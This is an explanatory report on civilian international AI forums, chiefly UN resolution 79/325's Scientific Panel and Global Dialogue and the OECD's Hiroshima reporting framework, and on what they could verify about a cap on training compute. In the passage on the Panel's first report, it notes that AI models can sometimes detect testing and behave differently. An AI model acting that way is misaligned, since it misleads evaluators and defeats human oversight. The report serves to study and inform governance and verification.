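# International AI forums outside the military field, and what they can verify

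## What the forums are and what verification means

International AI forums are bodies and meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence. Some belong to the United Nations, some are older organisations that have added AI to their work, and some are summits that last a few days and then move to a new host. Outside the military field, they deal with the risks of AI, its benefits and who shares in those benefits. What they can and cannot do becomes clearer if we ask who could check, and with what authority, that two states were keeping to an agreed cap on the size of AI training runs.

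In July 2026, AI workers asked the US government, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build more AI. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the request, gave the number of signers as 1,324, all employees of leading AI companies.

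### What a cap would limit

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called model weights. Developers start with weights that are close to random, feed the model huge quantities of text and other data, and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This process is called training, and one continuous round of it is a training run. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and running it does not change the weights.

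Both activities need compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran continuously for 100 days. A thousand of these chips would reach the same total in a thousand days, so a cap on the total does not by itself limit how many chips a state may own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can also set its threshold as a speed, in FLOP per second.

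A cap would target frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Compute is the obvious thing to count because it requires physical chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The chips fill large buildings, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this case. The brief presents the views of the board's scientists, not a UN position.

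Training compute is a useful but imperfect proxy for capability, according to the *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute which holds that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time. Most chips that run models can also train them, so counting chips does not show how their owner uses them.

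A cap could instead be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. A foreign government would have a more basic problem verifying such a limit, because the loss figure comes from the developer's own computers, whereas a hall full of chips is visible in satellite images.

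### Verification and what it is easily confused with

Parties have to make a promise specific enough to check. "Develop AI safely" is too vague, but "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" is much easier to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) first discusses translating goals into concrete claims, and then discusses verification methods.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, using evidence that the party cannot simply invent. Specialists call the party being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the Verifier could be a government body or a third party. Published definitions differ in breadth. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, include any process by which states can assess each other's compliance,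 so both spy satellites and invited inspectors qualify. Verification comes in degrees and rarely delivers certainty, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write of giving one party "greater confidence" in another.

Monitoring means observing activity, whether or not anyone has made a commitment about it. The research organisation Epoch AI monitors data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has identified sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a more determined search would probably find more. There is currently no rule to verify, but if a cap existed, the same images could serve as evidence of whether it was being followed.

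Evaluation tests what a model can do, or examines how its developer works. METR, an independent evaluator, had a high degree of access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers, which may well be true. But a rival government could not base a treaty on such an arrangement, because without those details it would have to take METR's judgement on trust.

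In voluntary reporting, the developer supplies its own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators to check such figures, but until they do, readers have to rely on the company's word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

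The only examples of AI verification between states are proposals. In one that MIRI describes, a data centre logs what its chips do, and a checker later repeats a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. If an operator disguised a forbidden training run as other work, the repeated results might not match the log. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing if they adopted the rules today, but could after five years of serious effort.

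Safety coordination is the wider term, covering joint work on tests, standards, incident reports, warnings or limits, with or without verification. States that trust each other very little can do quite a lot of it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. Either side could use the channel to warn the other, but it gives neither a way to check what it is told.

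### Six powers

A state can watch another state's territory from orbit without permission, but it needs permission to go inside a data centre there. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access, need the approval of the state under suspicion, or depend on rules about advanced chips. For anything that needs approval, an international body must cite its mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that its founding text gives it.

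Any forum fits somewhere on a scale of six powers, ordered roughly by how much a state gives up by agreeing to each.

| Power | Law | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | An invitation or a resolution | A host or small secretariat | Whatever participants choose to say |
| Assess evidence | A mandate for an expert body | Scientists and editors | Published work and volunteered data |
| Set standards | A procedure for adopting texts; national law or a treaty to make them binding | Technical committees | Knowledge of industry practice |
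| Receive reports | A duty to report, and rules on confidentiality | Analysts who can spot gaps | Regular data from states or companies |
| Inspect | Consent by treaty, and national law that binds private owners | Inspectors trained in chips, networks and security | Sites, hardware, records and employees |
| Impose consequences | Agreed penalties and a way to rule on a breach | Lawyers and adjudicators | Reliable findings, and control of something the violator needs |

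The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, has a mandate to assess evidence and publish reports, but not to set rules or enforce standards (The Next Web, 2026).

Receiving reports can come close to verification if somebody else holds matching records. In a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board finds promising, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The scheme is weak when a developer owns its data centres, because no other company controls access to the chips. A developer could also avoid the check by renting chips in a country outside the system.

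Inspection is much more demanding. Harack and colleagues say direct verification needs a body with the mandate, personnel and authority to examine activities itself. Its inspectors would visit declared sites, the data centres that a state or company has reported to it. To catch cheating elsewhere, they would also need challenge inspections, made at short notice when someone suspects a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections. They chose proposals that spell out enforcement or verification, so the counts reflect what designers of strict agreements think necessary, and governments may disagree. Attestation is a signed statement that a chip or secure processor produces about what it is or what it is running. It might one day replace some visits, provided the other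 side trusts the chip.

Checking can also take a milder, indirect form. In civil aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies can judge whether a state has written common standards into its own law, and leave national regulators to supervise companies closely. States can also send experts to examine one another, as members do in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct checks, which yield more reliable information, and Provers to prefer indirect ones, which protect their secrets.

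Consequences are possible without the lower rungs. For example, a government can restrict chip exports to a rival based on its own intelligence, without any inspector. But if many states are to apply a penalty together, they need a finding that they believe.

### Which forums count

Civilian AI forums come in five types. Universal UN bodies are open to every member state. Standing organisations have permanent staff and ongoing programmes. Treaty bodies get their powers from an agreement that states have joined. Summits are meetings to which a host invites leaders and often companies. Bilateral talks are between two governments.

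This report does not cover forums on military AI. These include the expert talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN General Assembly's exchanges on military AI, the Security Council's debates on AI and peace, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The report also leaves out understandings such as the one between Presidents Trump and Xi on keeping humans in charge of military AI, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the UN clearly separates military from non-military AI, and its Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all states, may deal only with non-military uses.

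Military and civilian uses are much harder to separate inside a data centre, because the same chips can train a model for a bank or for an army. If a cap on training runs exempted military sites, states could evade it by training models there. Covering those sites would mean asking states to open some of their most secret buildings to inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that a future treaty might have to cover it. Military secrecy therefore remains a problem for verification, even though this report excludes military forums.

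### Five views on who should do the work

Those who want the United Nations to lead point first to its membership. In remarks the United Nations published, Secretary-General António Guterres praised the Panel's science as drawn from every region and available to every government. Others would extend existing organisations and treaties, following the model of aviation or shipping, to avoid the years it takes to create new ones.

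Supporters of summits and government testing institutes put technical skill and speed ahead of including every country. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Advocates of a new inspection agency reply that a cap requires inspectors with a right of entry. In MIRI's account, international inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty.

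The remaining view leaves the decision to the states that build the most capable systems. Scott Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a global conversation will require the United States and China to lay the foundation for everyone else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, takes a harder line and says the United States wants dialogue, but it must not drift toward "global governance". These views can be combined, and IFP, for example, also wants Washington to use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

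Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can verify the use of compute, or claims about model weights, at an expense and loss of secrecy that anyone would accept. If they cannot, an inspection agency would have little to do, and forums can offer at most coordination without verification. Even if they can, inspections would still depend on states and companies letting inspectors in. The camps also disagree about membership. A universal forum leaves fewer places to move a forbidden training run, while a small group of leading states has fewer governments to persuade.

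## The view that the United Nations should lead

People who want the United Nations to lead on AI start their case with the many countries that own hardly any AI chips. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the United States and China have most of the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities. In the General Assembly, each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote, regardless of how many chips it owns. The UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, a count that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeats in its preliminary report.

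An agreed cap on training runs would be harder to evade if countries other than the United States and China also joined. About 11,600 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days of continuous work. Real training runs use their chips less fully, but even if an operator needed three times as many, that would be less than 0.2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. A developer could fit such a run into a country that isn't considered an AI power. Developers could therefore get around a cap signed only by the United States and China, unless those two countries also controlled where the chips went.

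Under a cap, even governments with no frontier developers would have obligations, such as reporting large data centres or refusing certain customers. They have more reason to comply with rules they helped to write. Legitimacy also matters when somebody cheats. If the accusation comes from a rival's intelligence service, the accused government can call it propaganda. That is harder to do when experts from every region support the finding. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, similarly argues that the UN's advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is its combination of universality and political legitimacy.

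Governments also need facts they do not suspect of serving a competitor, and few can produce their own. The Independent Scientific Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind.

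Some supporters want much more than discussion and science. In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. The centre described the Dialogue's mandate as turning scattered initiatives into a coherent governance architecture, but the founding text gives the Dialogue a much narrower mandate.

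### Resolution 79/325

Governments first promised the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In the Compact they also committed to identifying and mitigating the risks of emerging technologies, ensuring human oversight and promoting AI literacy. The UN General Assembly set the terms for the two bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote.

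Paragraph 1 creates a Panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The members choose their own two co-chairs, who must represent the developed and the developing world, and can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The paragraph gives the Panel no right to demand unpublished data from a state or a company.

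Under paragraph 2, every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify anyone, and the paragraph does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must weigh expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees may not serve, but the text does not bar employees of AI companies.

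The nationality rule limits the largest AI powers to a small share of the Panel's seats. Two Americans and two Chinese make up a tenth of the Panel, while the United States and China hold nine tenths of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

Paragraph 4 creates the Global Dialogue, where governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned. It lists seven subjects:

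- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Safety comes first on the list, but the paragraph defines the purpose of the whole Dialogue as advancing the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides, which have little to do with frontier risks. The list includes the development of open models but not control over who holds model weights.

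Under paragraphs 5 to 7, the Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, on the margins of another UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. Paragraph 8 requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas, which will feed into a high-level review of the Compact. This is harder than writing a summary, which the co-chairs can do without governments' agreement.

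Paragraph 9 encourages UN agencies to draw on both bodies when they help countries build AI capacity. Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and paragraph 11 invites voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and others, provided they are made public. For its first report, the Panel received money or help in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The report credits 21 people in secretariat roles. Nine were rapporteurs from other UN bodies, and two handled fundraising and logistics. This funding and staffing can produce a literature review but could not support inspectors in dozens of countries.

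Finally, paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to decide during the Compact review whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

### Why the non-military limit matters

The resolution's opening paragraph confines the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, a limit that grew stricter as governments negotiated. The second draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned it only when describing the Compact's own commitments as being in the non-military domain. The third draft said that the resolution focused on non-military AI and did not address military development or use. The fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, applied the limit to all activities of both bodies, and the final text kept this wording.

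The UN General Assembly deals with military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which expressly excludes the civilian domain. As written, the two resolutions divide the subject between them, but many data centres could fall under both.

If governments in the Dialogue agreed to report every data centre above a certain size, and one of them left a site off its list because the army rents part of it, the other delegations could not pursue the matter in that forum. Resolution 79/325 does not define the non-military domain or appoint anyone to decide whether a site falls within it. In practice, the state that owns the site would decide, and its rivals would be counting only the chips it chose to call civilian.

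The same problem is worse for model weights because they are so easy to copy. A state might promise that only a few licensed companies would hold the weights of a dangerous model. If its defence ministry also had a copy, a non-military forum would not cover it, and other states would learn little from the promise about who could use the model.

The Panel has had to decide what the limit excludes. It leaves out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. Yet it describes at some length how AI models have found old flaws in operating systems and browsers, an ability that armed forces would value as much as anyone. The limit depends on what the AI is for, but inspections and satellite images show equipment.

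The restriction probably also helped the resolution pass without a vote, since governments could support it without exposing their armed forces to questions. Any UN scheme for checking compute would have to remove some of that protection.

### The Panel's first report

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, through an open call and an independent review, according to IT-Online. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. They first met in March, then held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published their preliminary report on 1 July.

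The report's figures on concentration are directly relevant to a cap. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with a single company holding at least 80% of the world market at several steps. The Panel names ASML for the machines that print the finest chips, TSMC for making the chips and Nvidia for designing them. Private companies produced 91% of the year's notable AI models.

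Some of this would encourage a verifier, because a few suppliers could account for most new chips and a few hundred sites hold a large share of the computing power. But private companies in two countries would hold the evidence, and most UN members would have little to show an inspector. The figures also cover only known clusters, so they are a reasonable starting point for counting but leave out anything a government or company has hidden.

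The Panel's main warning about safeguards is that they cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Companies largely design the tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. The Panel says that without independent assessment like that used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

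Better tests would need more access. One promising method trains a second program to read a model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could check such a program on closed models only if developers gave trusted evaluators deeper access than they have now. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but its developers can't monitor what users do with downloaded copies or take them back.

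The Panel also discusses "AI verification", which it defines as assessing whether AI systems function as intended and calls an open challenge. Under a cap, one state would instead need to check whether another's training runs had stayed below the limit, and a state could comply even if its model behaved badly. The Panel's passage on verification does not discuss counting chips or inspecting data centres.

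The report makes no formal recommendations because the Assembly ruled them out in advance. The Panel defends this rule, arguing that a scientific mandate should keep its findings comparable across regions and "resilient to political cycles". If the report did make recommendations, a government that disliked one could use it as an excuse to reject the evidence.

The members come close to giving advice in places. They say companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among developers, governments and scientists. For a cap on training, they could report how often a detection method would miss a forbidden training run, but advising states on whether to adopt the method would be outside their role.

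The annual schedule is a more serious limitation. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, it would grow three to eight times between annual reports. The Panel has started to publish thematic briefs, which can fill some of the gap. The subjects it listed in July include the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Verification of compute was not on the list, but the Panel can choose further subjects without anyone's permission.

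### The first Global Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Consultations on several continents followed. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records that speakers at the opening in Geneva cited 1,600 written contributions. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* found that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society was the largest group of contributors. The initiative also considered the choice of co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, significant because Western powers have usually dominated such forums.

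The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The EU's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

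The attendance supports the claim to universality by either count, but it also shows how little such a meeting can settle. If 163 delegations shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have less than six minutes to speak, even with no time set aside for companies or campaign groups.

According to IISD, the four priorities in Guterres's address were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Verification came up in the session on safe AI, where the United Nations' transcript shows Costa Rica calling for incident reports that work across borders and for safety claims that others can verify. Costa Rica could present the idea at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue had no procedure for developing it into a scheme.

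On 8 September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw governments and others converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that cooperation is needed because no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

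None of the four areas is about limiting training runs or testing frontier models. Compute comes up because many countries want more of it, and CADE reports calls for greater investment, whereas a cap would restrict it. The two aims can coexist if the cap's threshold is high enough to leave ordinary projects alone, and poorer countries might accept a duty to report in return for access to chips. But a majority that came to Geneva for capacity would want that bargain in writing before agreeing to any limit.

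### How far the two bodies can go

On the scale of six powers, the Dialogue has the power to convene and the Panel has the power to assess evidence. Neither sets standards or has a right to receive reports, inspect sites or impose consequences. The "common understandings" due in 2027 could influence standards elsewhere, but resolution 79/325 gives them no legal force. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue is not a regulator and cannot bind anyone. It expects the Dialogue to have influence by setting the agenda, as the Internet Governance Forum does, and through shared expectations about how states should behave.

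Critics can fairly ask whether the Panel is independent enough even for its modest role. Governments nominate candidates, and both governments and companies can fund the work. The UN's digital office provides the secretariat, and the UN has an interest in who leads. The Panel says openly that it "proceeds from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale. People who prefer the OECD or a US-Chinese agreement dispute that premise, and it seems out of place in a report with a scientific, non-political mandate.

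The Panel's defenders can point to several protections. Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content, although the United Nations University employs them. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. These rules protect fairly well against outside pressure, but less well against assumptions that most members already share. If the Panel had to judge whether a particular state had broken a cap, it would need stricter rules, such as requiring nationals of the accused state and of its chief accuser to stand aside.

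Another complaint is that a forum open to everyone can agree only on what nobody opposes. The Center on International Cooperation, which favours the UN, concedes that the inclusiveness that gives the UN legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Tech Policy Press's *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* warned that the Dialogue could become a symbolic event, well attended but ignored by most. The article called for a short list of workstreams with named leads, a reporting cycle and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence.

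Supporters reply that the first cycle had to show that a universal process could work at all. The summary was the co-chairs' own document, so they could record disagreement in it, and they wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In the second cycle the co-chairs need governments to agree, which makes empty wording more likely. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for the New York meeting of 3–4 May 2027.

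The Dialogue's 2027 meeting may be its last. The resolution convenes the Dialogue annually, but it names locations only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the Dialogue's future to the review of the Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* puts it between October 2027 and August 2028. The Panel's members serve until early 2029, so they could still be in office with no Dialogue at which to present their work. Those who want a stronger UN role can press for it at the review, but paragraph 12 does not oblige the Assembly even to consider renewal.

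### What a new resolution could add

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Assembly could use the review to renew both bodies, give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or deepen the UN's mandate on AI. For verification, the easiest addition would be to ask the Panel to compare ways of checking compute and weights, including their costs, their error rates and the secrets each would expose. The Panel has said it is ready for new tasks from member states, and such a comparison would still be non-prescriptive.

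The Assembly could also go a step further and invite states to file reports, as it did in 1991 when it created the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons to that register. An equivalent for AI might list declared sites and give notice of very large training runs. Other states could compare the entries with satellite images and chip sales, which would make some false reports riskier, but a state could avoid this check by not filing.

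Tech Policy Press suggests another possibility, peer review inspired by the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records in turn. A similar review for AI could show whether states had written agreed safety rules into their laws, but examiners who only attended meetings in Geneva could not measure a training run.

Any of these schemes would need reliable funding and a clearer scope. The Assembly controls the UN's regular budget, so it could pay for a permanent technical staff instead of relying on donors. It also wrote the non-military limit and could narrow it, perhaps by letting the two bodies discuss any data centre above a certain size regardless of who uses it. States that accepted resolution 79/325 because of the limit might vote against that change.

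No General Assembly resolution could force a state to report its chips, admit an inspector or stop a training run. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations to states, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget. They also do not bind companies, which answer to national law. The Security Council can impose obligations when it finds a threat to international peace, but the United States and China can each veto them.

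The Assembly can, however, start negotiations on a treaty and adopt the text. Once the treaty enters into force, it binds the states that have ratified it. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, in 1996. That treaty has still not entered into force, and the United States and China are among the states that must still ratify it.

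## The view that existing organisations and treaties should be extended

The founders of a new agency have to agree on its seat, budget and voting rules before they can hire an inspector, and full ratification of its treaty may then take decades. Extending an existing organisation could avoid much of this delay. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, already collects reports from AI companies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, already writes technical standards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that one speaker at a closed discussion in July saw the UN's most plausible role as coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

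Some of these organisations do intrusive work in other fields. Countries that have joined the OECD's convention against foreign bribery send examiners to one another's capitals to question prosecutors and companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a 1987 treaty that allows a committee of experts to visit prisons and police cells after notifying the government. Supporters of extension hope that governments would accept AI inspectors more readily from an organisation they already know. AI inspections would still need a new legal text, because the right to visit a prison does not include a right to enter a data centre.

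### The OECD and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD's founding convention of 1960 obliges members to give the organisation the information it needs for its work. It also allows decisions that bind members, provided every member agrees or abstains. The OECD has so far used a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies instead.

The questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That December, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks and publishing reports (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The G7 then called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring the code's "voluntary application", according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).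 The OECD launched its first questionnaire in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (2026), launched on 28 May, is shorter than the previous version and has separate guidance for companies that develop models, build applications or only use them. Many questions now have boxes to tick. Developers can use the framework to report that outsiders have attacked their models to find flaws, that government testing institutes took part, and that they share incident reports with public authorities.

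In 2025 the OECD asked an open question about what measures kept model weights in a secure environment. In the new format, a company can tick a box to say that it stores them in "secure, access-controlled environments", and further boxes to say that it logs access or uses special security hardware. Ticked boxes are easier to compare, but a company could tick the same box whether it relied on a guarded building or a password. The company must also describe its main security measures, but it can choose how much detail to give.

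None of the questions on risk, security or governance is about the size of a company's training runs or the location of its chips, so even complete and honest reports would not show whether anyone had exceeded a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in both years, and the Paris transport operator RATP joined in 2026. The update was meant to attract smaller organisations and seems to have done so, but a cap on frontier training would concern only a handful of developers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. Two of them, Mistral AI and SoftBank, were not yet on the 2026 list in November.

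No Chinese company appears in either year. Bogen and colleagues explain that a company must be from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions.

The OECD states on the page listing the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff checked only that a company came from an eligible place, had answered every question and had supplied working links. Companies had to declare that their answers were true to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD could ask for non-public supporting information. If a company gave false information or acted against its own report, the OECD could penalise it by removing its name and logo from a list on a web page. Since staff did not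 assess the answers, somebody else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to discover that they were false.

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described attacking their own models to find flaws but rarely gave error rates. Some of the companies with the most resources gave less detail and relied on policies they had already published. The study attributes these problems partly to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how. It recommends that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did the audit and what they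 found.

The OECD's work on AI incidents is closer to something rival governments could use. Its definitions separate an AI incident, in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that companies keep out of the news. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July discussion warned that different reporting methods would make it hard to compare incidents across jurisdictions. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions. The United States and China could do the same for their new incident channel, and could use the OECD's wording without China having to join the OECD.

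On the scale of six powers, the OECD can convene governments, assess evidence and receive reports that companies choose to send. Its members could go further and adopt a binding decision requiring each of them to collect the size and location of every very large training run on its territory. National authorities could then punish false figures. The United States alone could block such a decision, and the G7 has recently shown little interest in the process. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June 2026 did not mention the process, although version 2.0 had launched less than three weeks earlier.

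### ITU, ISO and IEC: agreeing how to count

A duty to report training runs would also need a rule for measuring them. Engineers often estimate the compute for a training run as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 10¹² such weights, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under a cap of 10²⁶.

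However, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This can add up to two operations per weight for each token, so the chips would actually perform about 8ND, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run is therefore illegal only if the cap counts every operation the chips perform, rather than just those the mathematics requires. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count failed runs, later rounds of training, training text generated by another model, and operations on less precise numbers, which chips perform faster.

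A technical standard could settle these questions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Under their statutes, both are associations of national standards bodies, with one member per country, rather than treaty bodies. The United States and China both take part.

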